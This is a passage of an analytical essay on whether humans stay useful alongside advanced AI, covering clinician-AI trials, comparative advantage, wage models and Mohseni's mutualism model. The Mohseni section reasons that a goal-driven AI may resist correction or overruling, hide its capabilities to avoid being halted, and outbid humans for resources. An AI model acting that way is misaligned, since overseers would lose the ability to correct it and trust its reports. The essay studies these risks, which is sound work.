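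Doctors probably have more to add when choosing a treatment than when diagnosing the disease. The physician Parsons, in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), imagines two 68-year-old men newly diagnosed with early prostate cancer. Several treatments are reasonable, and which is best depends on the man. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that nine primary care physicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent after they saw AI advice. But it cites other work in which clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. Some of the doctors' advantage may be temporary, since a patient could tell an AI about his life as easily as he tells his doctor.

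### Are poor interfaces and training to blame?

Bentegeac and colleagues blame the shortfall in their trial on how clinicians and AI work together. GPT-5 had the right answer in all 178 cases, so they see the problem as "uptake" of those answers and recommend better interfaces and training. If they are right, we can infer little from weak results about the limits of human–AI teams, because nobody has yet built good ones.

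The evidence for training is encouraging but incomplete. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians in a lower-middle-income country scored 71.4 per cent with AI and 42.6 per cent without it after a course in AI literacy. This compares scores with and without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the AI.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most did not let participants learn from experience, for instance through feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI teams performed somewhat better in studies that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with complementarity when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This makes sense, because people can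 hardly learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out who was right. But the comparison is between different studies, and the paper describes the overall effect of feedback as tentative.

Evidence on interface design is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave clinicians a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Among 70 clinicians, those who used the system scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, compared with 75 per cent for those with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, not significantly better than either group that used the system. These groups came much closer to the AI's score than clinicians did in Goh's trial, though that trial used a different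 model. The order of opinions made no significant difference, although having the clinician go first should keep the two judgments more independent.

Simpler changes have done less. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested the explanation that doctors tell the chatbot too little, and found that those who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of the advice matters a great deal in radiology, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI.

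Better interfaces and training could plausibly bring a team up to the AI's level, since much of the present loss comes from people rejecting good advice. They would not by themselves raise it above that level. If a team chooses between the human's answer and the AI's, the most it can gain over the AI is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the human is right. In the knee-scan study this was 14 per cent, so a team that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 95 per cent instead of 77. Those radiologists had plenty to contribute, and the capability gap was not what limited the team's score.

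As AI improves, however, the possible gain shrinks. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a human can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and by less if they share some of its mistakes. That gain may matter where an error could kill someone. But the human would have to recognise the one case in a hundred that needs correcting, and mostly leave the other ninety-nine alone.

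## Whether mutual need would keep the relationship good for humans

A person whose judgment no longer improves an AI's answers might still be worth employing, because an AI that spends an hour on one job can't spend it on another. Economists call this comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other things to do it than the other party would, even if it is worse at every task. Many people rely on this idea when they hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other and so keep treating each other well.

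### Trading with someone better at everything

Suppose an AI and a human can each do research or care for the sick.

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In this example, the AI is 1,000 times better than the human at research and 200 times better at care. But it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while the human gives up only 2. Both therefore gain if the human provides care in exchange for the AI's research, at any rate between 2 and 10 units of research per unit of care. At a rate of 6, she receives 3 units of research for an hour's care, which is half a unit, when she could have produced only 1 unit by doing research herself. The AI gives her 3 units of research for care that it would have had to give up 5 units to provide itself.

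She can never earn more than 5 units an hour this way, because above that price the AI would do better to provide the care itself. It could do her hour's work in 18 seconds, the time it takes to produce 5 units of research. If the AI became ten times better at both research and care, its own output would rise to 10,000 units an hour, but her maximum would still be 5. Her maximum rises only if the AI improves faster at research than at care.

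This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the human can live on 5 units. She needs food, land and energy, which others may also want. Suppose the resources that sustain her for an hour could instead run a second AI for an hour. That AI would produce 1,000 units of research, while she can offer at most 5, so she would be outbid in an open market. Trade protects her only if her hourly upkeep would run an AI for less than 18 seconds, the time it takes to produce 5 units. She could live very well by renting out land and energy if she owned plenty of both, but her protection would then come from ownership rather than work.

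### Smith's case for lasting jobs

Noah Smith, the economist who considers AI already superintelligent, is a prominent defender of the idea that human jobs could last. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argued that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. When he reposted the piece in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that this was possible, although the original had added "perhaps even likely".

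His argument relies on a limit on computing power, which constrains AI but not humans. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, and a human doctor produces $200. With the same computing power, the AI could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Although the AI is five times better at the appointment, it makes sense to leave the patient to the human because the AI's computing power is worth more in engineering.

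Critics often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for anything less valuable would mean giving up more and more value. This is correct but incomplete, because the human's pay rises only if the value of the AI's best use grows faster than the value of its work in the human's job. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more broadly that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions, which break down far from the conditions it was designed for.

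Smith makes an exception for energy, which humans and AI both need. If people could easily turn more energy into more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve humans to run more AI. He doubts this will happen, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing power expensive. He also expects most governments to step in if lives are at stake, and in 2026 he recommended laws to stop data centres taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Where comparative advantage fails, he therefore relies on governments to protect people, which works only while humans can make and enforce such laws.

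Working horses are the standard example of comparative advantage failing. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, and their feed was getting cheaper. But they also took up urban land and human time, which Smith explains had become more profitable to use in other ways. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than before. It adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that humans could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks but earn a fraction of their present wages.

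The comparison with horses is limited because humans own land and run governments, so they don't have to accept whatever the market offers for their labour. Horses had no property or vote, and their owners decided whether they would breed. The horses' decline is good evidence that being relatively useful isn't enough to secure a living, but it is little help in predicting how long humans would keep their property and political power.

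### Wages once AI can do all the work

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how wages change as machines take over more tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. In the model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a level of complexity that keeps rising. The tasks also depend on each other, so an economy can't make up for a shortage of one by doing much more of another.

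At first automation raises wages, because machines do more of the work and people are still scarce in the tasks that remain. Later wages fall, because too many people crowd into too few tasks. In one example, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. By the time machines can do 91 per cent, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital, even though only humans can do the last 9 per cent.

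That example holds the amount of capital fixed. If people invest in more machines, they raise the demand for the human work that remains, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages can fall if automation goes too fast, even if machines never take over all work. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. A shortage of a resource such as minerals makes the outcome for wages worse, while AI that speeds up innovation can raise everyone's income, including wages.

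Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds more precisely that once AI can do all work and computing power is abundant, human work is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. This is the 5-unit limit in the example of research and care. Restrepo also explains why the worker in that example could expect to earn the full 5 units. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it generally makes both goods, and its own costs set the price. A huge AI sector would do both research and care, so care would sell for 10 units of research, and the human's half-unit of care would sell for 5.

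Workers' pay would then stop rising while the economy kept growing, and labour's share of income would approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Even at the higher estimate, eight billion human brains together perform fewer than 10^28.

Yet Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn no less than before AGI. If a representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce what they used to earn. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently, that move couldn't raise total output, so they must already be earning at least that much.

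This result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh measure the 85 per cent fall from a peak created by partial automation. In their basic model, wages are the same under full automation as under no automation, so workers lose everything that automation had added to their pay but don't fall below where they started. A fall that large would still be disastrous for people with mortgages.

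The zone without AI would also need land and energy. Restrepo grants that his argument fails if output depends on such limited resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply and partly because people own these resources and would collect the rising rents. Humans would then rely on institutions that protect what they own, as in Smith's exception.

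Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI it would make no noticeable difference. People could still have jobs and reasonable pay in that world. But a strike would achieve almost nothing, so their work would give them little say over anything else.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Sceptics of trade with a superintelligence often point out that people don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) replies that people would if they could. Ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops and check inside walls for leaks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day. People can't take this work by force, since they can only kill the ants and recover a few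 crumbs.

Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what to do or make them understand that they will be paid, and ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement for even five minutes. Humans and AI can talk to each other, so the comparison fails on the most important point. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this argument with Restrepo's paper, since a superintelligence would also have more valuable things to do than every small job.

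Grace is persuasive about ants, but communication makes trade possible without guaranteeing it. Conquerors have usually been able to talk to the people whose land they took. She also concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. At that point humans might be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans.

One of her examples shows a further problem. She says that if people could tell ants to leave a house or be killed, both sides would gain from the deal. The ants would rather leave than die, but they might have been even better off if nobody had built the house.

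### When both sides gain from a bad bargain

The preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model around the difference between each side's no-interaction baseline, which is what it would have if the other didn't exist, and its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. When a shopkeeper pays a gang not to burn down his shop, both do better than if bargaining had failed, but the shopkeeper is worse off than if the gang had never come. Mutualism requires both sides to do better than their no-interaction baselines, but bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement points.

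In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

- Human productivity, s, is how much humans can do with a given amount of resources. It is 1 before AI and rises with AI's help.
- Capability, κ, is how much of its own goal the AI can achieve with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity the AI keeps if humans stop contributing. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
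- Alignment, α, is the weight the AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment, which covers any agreement between an AI's aims and human interests.

For calculations, Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is human productivity. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. With this formula, the share that would restore this level, xh, is 1/s. If AI makes humans ten times as productive, they need a tenth of the resources to live as well as before.

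Now suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all, so α is 0. If humans cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). Alone, with all the resources, it would produce κθ. Cooperation pays for the AI only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ

which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. Humans do better than before AI only if x is more than xh. Some share can satisfy both sides only if θ is less than 1 − xh. (The AI must also be willing to give up enough to keep humans working, which could be more than xh.)

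Capability cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the inequality. An AI that is a hundred times more capable gains a hundred times as much from human help, but it also produces a hundred times as much without that help. Greater capability therefore doesn't end the exchange unless it also makes the AI more independent.

With s at 10, humans need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. If the AI would keep 80 per cent of its productivity without them, it could give them up to a fifth and still gain, so any share between a tenth and a fifth leaves both better off. If it would keep 95 per cent, it would give them at most a twentieth. Even with that share, their welfare would be about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before. These figures are the same whether κ is 10 or 1,000.

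Comparative advantage guarantees only that humans add something, so θ is below 1. In the example of research and care, the AI alone can do about 99.5 per cent of what it can do with the human's help, so it would give up at most half a per cent of the resources to keep her. In Mohseni's model, that share would restore her old standard of living only if AI had made those resources about 200 times as productive in her hands.

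A bargain that could benefit both sides may still leave humans worse off than before. Suppose that refusing to cooperate would halve humans' former welfare, to 0.32. An AI with almost all the bargaining power would give them just enough resources to keep them working. If a twentieth of the resources is enough, their welfare is again 0.39, even if the AI depends on them completely. Rival AIs competing for human help would offer more, but never more than the help is worth to them.

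Mohseni tested the model on 16,384 combinations of values. In about 62 per cent of them, some share would have left both sides better off, but with an AI that didn't care about them, humans ended up better off than before AI in about 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't estimates of what will happen.

Humans who were no longer useful could still threaten to do damage. To keep their old standard of living when s is 10, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what a fully independent AI could produce. Losing 5 units of output would be serious for an AI with a κ of 10, but an AI with a κ of 1,000 would lose only 0.5% of what it could produce. A peace that relied on such threats wouldn't be a mutualism either, because the AI would do better if humans didn't exist.

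### How much the AI would have to care

If the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. To restore that standard, it has to give up κ × xh units of its own goal for 0.63 units of human welfare. It does better than it would without humans only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ × xh

This gives the minimum alignment under any method of bargaining. Mohseni also derives the exact requirement for an AI with all the bargaining power, which is κ/(κ + m), where m is the welfare humans would gain per unit of resources from receiving slightly more than xh. That requirement is higher because only the AI's own care for humans leads it to give them that much. The table applies both formulas.

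| Capability κ | Human productivity s | Share humans need, xh | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

At a κ of 10, the AI gives up 1 unit of output to restore human welfare. At 1,000, it gives up 100 units for the same human benefit, so it has to care about humans far more. The exact figures mean little, because measuring either side's payoff in different units would change them. Mohseni relies only on the trend, in which the required alignment approaches perfect as κ grows.

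The last row shows how much this trend depends on s staying fixed. If humans become more productive as fast as the AI does, the share they need shrinks as fast as the AI's use for it grows, so the requirement stays at 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. Humans would still need the AI to care about them somewhat, but near-perfect alignment would be unnecessary.

The trend depends on an assumption that Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. It says that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from that unit at their old standard of living. The premise would be false for an AI whose only goal was to prove a particular theorem and which had no use for more computers afterwards. When Mohseni reran his tests with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, none of the combinations required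 an α of 0.9 or more.

People often argue that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. That supports part of the premise, since it suggests that an AI with such a goal would always seek more. But it doesn't show that the AI's use for resources would keep outgrowing human needs, which Mohseni acknowledges is a separate assumption. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have open-ended goals, and its developers might be able to give it goals that it can satisfy.

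### Growth, neglect and the law

Mohseni accepts that economic growth from AI would make humans very cheap to support, but argues that low cost wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to support them. This follows in his model because the AI can't use any resources left to humans, and the model assumes it has some use for those resources. He also argues that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. That seems true of human bodies, but it's an empirical claim that his model doesn't establish.

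A related objection is that an AI that doesn't need humans could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep what they had before AI. The mutualism would end, but that wouldn't hurt them. His prediction that humans would be worse off depends on the AI wanting something they have. It could then harm them without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy, as in Smith's exception.

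Matthew Barnett takes a more hopeful view in a 2024 essay on granting AIs freedom. As Mohseni reports it, he argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Slave owners were cruel partly because they needed their slaves' labour, and an independent AI would not need ours. But people have also driven others out to take their land, without wanting their labour. Independence would not remove that motive, which depends on how much the AI wants what humans have.

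Mohseni accepts that humans who care only about consumption could be satisfied with few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. He adds that humans may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI that cares about its goal, even a limited one, has a reason to resist correction, and the more effective the correction, the more the AI has to care about humans to tolerate it. Partnership requires that humans have a say as well as material comfort, and an AI might feed everyone on Earth but still refuse to let them overrule it.

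If AI remains a tool, the bargain is with whoever controls it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them. Institutions might also protect humans. Some people propose laws that bind both humans and AIs, including legal rights for AIs that would make long-term trade possible. Mohseni replies that such laws need an enforcer. Once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

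This reply overlooks a motive that doesn't require any care for humans. An AI might enforce property law because it owns property and fears other AIs, and it might protect human property to avoid weakening a rule it relies on. This would require several AIs that needed the same law and were unable or unwilling to agree on an exception for humans. Most of Mohseni's results treat AI as a single party, so they can't settle whether such a legal order would last.

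Mohseni's conclusion also depends on AI becoming independent as it becomes more capable, which he assumes but doesn't prove. Some economists expect new tasks for humans to keep appearing, and if they're right, AI's dependence on humans may never end. Robots would probably have to take over the whole supply chain for chips and power before AI could do without humans. Mohseni therefore recommends that people monitor how much AI still needs from humans, not only how capable it is.

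Humans could stop before that point. If they expect worse terms once the AI is stronger, they have a reason to halt its development while they still can, even if continuing on fair terms would benefit both sides. A credible promise of fair terms would prevent such a wasteful halt, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforces it. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, humans halt wastefully in 65 per cent of cases when the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86 per cent when α is 0.8. Moderate care can make halting more attractive because it improves humans' current deal. Wasteful halts disappear only once α is slightly above 0.995.

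To choose the right moment, humans would also have to know how capable the AI was. If they would halt any highly capable AI, every such AI that wants to continue, even a well-aligned one, has a reason to hide what it can do. Mohseni advises against halting an AI for its capability alone.

### Which humans would keep their leverage

An AI could depend heavily on human work and still pay most workers badly. If several identical groups can each supply what it needs, they have a reason to undercut one another, and the price falls until the winning group gets no more than it would have without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however much the AI depends on the work. A supplier keeps its leverage only if nobody can undercut it, as with the only maker of an essential machine or a coalition of workers that can keep all its members from making separate deals.

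The AI's dependence therefore helps the people who control what it needs. In another of his examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and supply chain that AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, this group stays above its old standard of living until the AI would keep 92 per cent of its productivity without the group. To do the same, everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when the AI is only half independent. Much of this gap comes from assuming that most people have less bargaining power than the group and lose more if bargaining fails. If they matched the group on both, they would need no care from a half-independent AI either.

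Those assumptions are plausible for people who can easily replace one another and have little saved. Whether the owners of the chips shared what they received for the chips might matter more to these people than how much AI needed humanity.

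## What humans could contribute besides labour

If their labour no longer mattered to AI, humans might still have other things to offer a shared civilization. People have suggested knowledge of their own wants, consent, goods that others value because a person made them, an independent check on AI's mistakes, a variety of cultures, and someone to answer for decisions. These suggestions can be sorted fairly well by whether a superintelligence could supply the same thing without a human.

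No AI, however capable, can replace a human's contribution when the human is part of what someone values. A father who wants his daughter to speak at his seventieth birthday wouldn't get what he wanted if an AI wrote and delivered a better speech. But a patient who wants a tumour removed loses nothing if a machine does it better than a surgeon. The surgeon's contribution only helps to reach a result, so anything that reaches the result equally well can replace it.

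This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an irreplaceable contribution still needs somebody who values it. Only one man can supply a poem written by him, even if the poem is terrible and nobody wants to read it. It also matters a great deal whether the AI or another human values the contribution.

### Knowing what one wants

To help people, an AI has to find out what they want, and each person seems to be the best source. A patient knows how her pain feels and whether she would rather be at home. But an AI that observed her for long enough might learn to predict her choices better than she could.

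In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues built AI simulations of 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey about 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

That score may reflect little knowledge of the individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that a program can score well by giving everyone the average answer to each question, if most people's answers are close to it. They therefore subtracted the average and asked whether AI could predict how each person differed from it. For example, one person may like jazz more than average and cilantro less.

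They tested this on four public datasets. In one of them, 2,058 people had answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice, about four weeks apart. The repeated answers showed that 61 per cent of the variation around the average was stable and the rest was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like the taste for jazz, and the AI recovered about a tenth of it. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets, guessing the average answer scored better than the AI. Other models, richer descriptions of each person and extra training on human answers all left most of the question-specific part unexplained.

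Peng, Gui and colleagues had found a similar result in 19 preregistered studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Simulations based on more than 500 of a person's answers scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Simulations based on only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

So the AI in these studies predicted how people in general would answer much better than how a particular person would. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because Ahn and colleagues found that a simple statistical model explained two to three times as much of the variation from the same records when it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. A survey also contains much less information about someone than years of their messages and purchases. With access to those, a superintelligence might well predict people better than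 they predict themselves, so self-knowledge looks replaceable as a source of information. A superintelligence couldn't feel the patient's pain for her, but her being in pain doesn't contribute anything to anyone else.

### Why a predicted yes is not consent

Suppose an AI can predict with certainty that a woman would agree to an operation. She is awake in the waiting room, but the surgeon relies on the prediction and anaesthetises her without asking. He has assaulted her, even though she gets the treatment she would have chosen. Consent is an act by which she changes what he is allowed to do to her. From the prediction he learns only what would happen if he asked, and that doesn't give him permission, just as a perfect opinion poll doesn't put anyone in office.

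Doctors do have to rely on predictions when a patient can't answer. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend training an AI on a patient's own data to estimate what she would have wanted. They cite an early prototype that was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, which its developers consider at least as good as the accuracy typically estimated for human surrogates. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if the patient left evidence of her wishes, people can read it directly, and if she didn't, the AI can at best rely on what similar people want. The findings of Ahn and colleagues give some support to the second half of this objection.

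Even an excellent predictor of patients' preferences would only be a substitute for consent when nobody can obtain it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what a patient would have decided from the question of whether doctors should act on it, and says that an adult who is able to decide should be guided by her own wishes rather than by a surrogate or a forecast. She can still use a forecast as advice, since it may show her what she is likely to regret.

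Asking her also lets her refuse for a reason nobody foresaw. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about their care unpredictably. Forecasts can also influence the choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times while an AI predicted what they would do. The paper concludes that even an arbitrary prediction can bring about the behaviour it predicts. An AI that told people what they were about to agree to might therefore cause some of them to agree.

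Consent is the best candidate so far for something only humans can supply. A decision is legitimate, roughly, if whoever made it had the right to make it, and for many decisions about people's bodies, homes and governments, that right comes from the people themselves. A superintelligence could probably write a better constitution for Portugal than the Portuguese could, but only the Portuguese could accept it or appoint the superintelligence to accept it on their behalf.

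An AI may not want human consent. Conquerors have usually managed without it, and an AI with no interest in legitimacy would lose nothing by not asking. Even an AI that did ask would gain little legitimacy from people who couldn't safely refuse. Consent therefore gives humans no leverage over an AI that doesn't already care about treating them rightly, though this objection doesn't show that anything else could take the place of consent.

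Human consent is also relevant to only some decisions. For example, AI systems may not need anyone's permission to rearrange their own computers on a distant moon.

### Things people value because a person made them

Sam Altman, in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, argues that humans have a lasting advantage because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. The economist Alex Imas bases an economic argument on a similar idea in *What will be scarce?* He expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, which covers goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them.

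Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. People eat at least as much as they did then, but as food became cheap they spent their extra income on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, people will again have money to spend on something else. Imas expects them to want things that others can't have, because the desire to be ahead of other people is never satisfied. In his experiments, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. In a separate experiment, in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 per cent to the value of an AI-made one.

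Philip Trammell, another economist, replied that this prediction should already have come true. Since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on goods valued for their human origin. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers. Presumably people kept inventing other things to buy, and AI would speed that up. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial, which seems uncertain if Trammell is right about new products.

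Buyers' stated opinions suggest that they strongly prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less valuable when a label attributed them to AI. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans, though saying so did not commit them to paying.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared what people would pay for computer games designed by humans and by AI. In three studies with 1,025 Americans, participants designed simple games by sending three rounds of requests to an AI coding agent. Other games came from an AI that sent the same agent a single request and never tested the result. Buyers then named the most they would pay to play each game instead of a plain black-and-white version, and they had to pay if a randomly drawn price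 was lower. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators did better than amateurs in buyers' ratings, but they still did worse than the AI.

Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference to their offers. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money didn't help the human-designed games either. The experiment could have missed a modest premium for human design, since the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way on the effect of the label. An AI had also written the code for every game, so "human-designed" meant only that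 a person had typed some requests, which takes much less human work than building a chair by hand.

The results for prints and games are compatible if people care about human origin mainly when they buy something unique or know the maker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that buyers might prefer human work if they and the maker knew each other, although labels did not create that preference. Sellers would also need a reliable way to prove that a human did the work, since buyers who saw no labels thought the AI's games were 59 per cent likely to be human-designed and the humans' games 58 per cent likely.

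Imas counts nursing, teaching and therapy as relational work too, but machines may be able to replace much of that work. A patient who wants a nurse's skill and attention might be content with a machine that offered more of both. A visit from an old friend, which nobody pays for, is a much clearer case of something that has to come from a particular person.

In nearly all these examples, the demand comes from other humans. People could cut each other's hair and buy each other's paintings indefinitely, but an AI with no interest in either would lose nothing if they stopped. It might care about human art because it cared about humans, or it might come to like the art itself, but it wouldn't have a reason to care about something just because a human made it.

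### Checking, variety and responsibility

Humans learn about the world differently from AI, so they might notice mistakes that AI systems share. But any other check that caught those mistakes would work as well, and developers could build AI systems on different data to check each other. Human checking also adds less as AI improves. Checking an AI's aims is harder to hand over, because one AI's assurance about another is weak evidence if nobody knows whether any AI is honest. Humans should probably keep that job until they have good reason to trust a replacement, which could take a long time. They would keep it because of what they didn't yet know about AI, not because anyone valued human checking for its own sake.

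The case for variety goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who wanted different "experiments of living" so that people could find out which ways of life were worth adopting. Thousands of cultures have tried things that no single planner would have thought of. As a source of ideas, however, this variety may not be hard for AI to match. Conlon and Schwardmann compared games by several hundred designers with games from one model that received the same prompt every time, and found no group of human games that was better than anything the model produced. AI simulations of people tend to give a narrower range of answers than real people. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, extra training widened the range from 63 to 93 per cent of the human range, but made the simulations worse at matching particular people.

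Cultures also matter to the people who live in them, and AI can't replace those people. Most of those who would mind losing Welsh, for example, are Welsh. A superintelligence could speak the language perfectly, but that wouldn't keep it alive as one that children grow up speaking at home.

Humans might also contribute responsibility, though the case for this is less straightforward. When a decision goes badly, an insurance fund could compensate the victims, and engineers could correct or shut down a faulty system without blaming anyone. But victims often also want a person who can explain the decision, apologise and accept punishment, and it is unclear whether an AI could do any of these in a way that would satisfy them. If a hospital had a doctor sign for decisions she could neither understand nor change, however, she would be a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such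 a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Humans can therefore contribute responsibility only for decisions over which they have some real control.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if nobody needed their help. He imagines a "solved world", where technology can do anything physically possible and people govern themselves well. Losing paid jobs would be the lesser problem there, because much of leisure would lose its practical purpose too. People exercise to stay fit and study to learn, and in a solved world they could get both results without the effort. Even parents might find that a machine was better at bringing up their children.

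Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, have richer experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, such as winning a game whose rules forbid help from AI. A machine can't achieve such a purpose for them, because doing it themselves is part of the goal. Other people and traditions would also give them reasons to act. If a grandmother wants her family to cook the holiday meal by hand, they have a reason to do so even if machines could cook it better.

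John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) welcomes the end of work, because he thinks work is bad for most people and getting worse. His worry is that machines will take over everything else too, leaving people with little influence on what happens in the world. People could upgrade themselves with technology to keep up, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they give up trying to run the world and turn to games, crafts and other pursuits where little is at stake. He borrows from Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

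Chess gives some support to Bostrom and Danaher, who both explain how people could live well without being needed. Computers have been better than every human player for about two decades, and millions of people still play. But even if Bostrom and Danaher are right, humans living this way would not be contributing to anything the AI did. Danaher more or less accepts this in his account of a virtual utopia.

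In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that calling AI "superhuman" measures humans by their output and loses sight of what they value about being human. She asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She doesn't dispute that powerful and unreliable AI is dangerous.

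Vallor is right that people aren't worth less because a machine outperforms them, and defining superintelligence by cognitive work needn't imply that they are. But worth is different from contribution. A newborn baby matters enormously without helping to support the family. Her argument also relies on AI having no inner life. She claims this about the systems of 2024, but it may not be true of every later one.

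### Contributing to a civilization or living well in it

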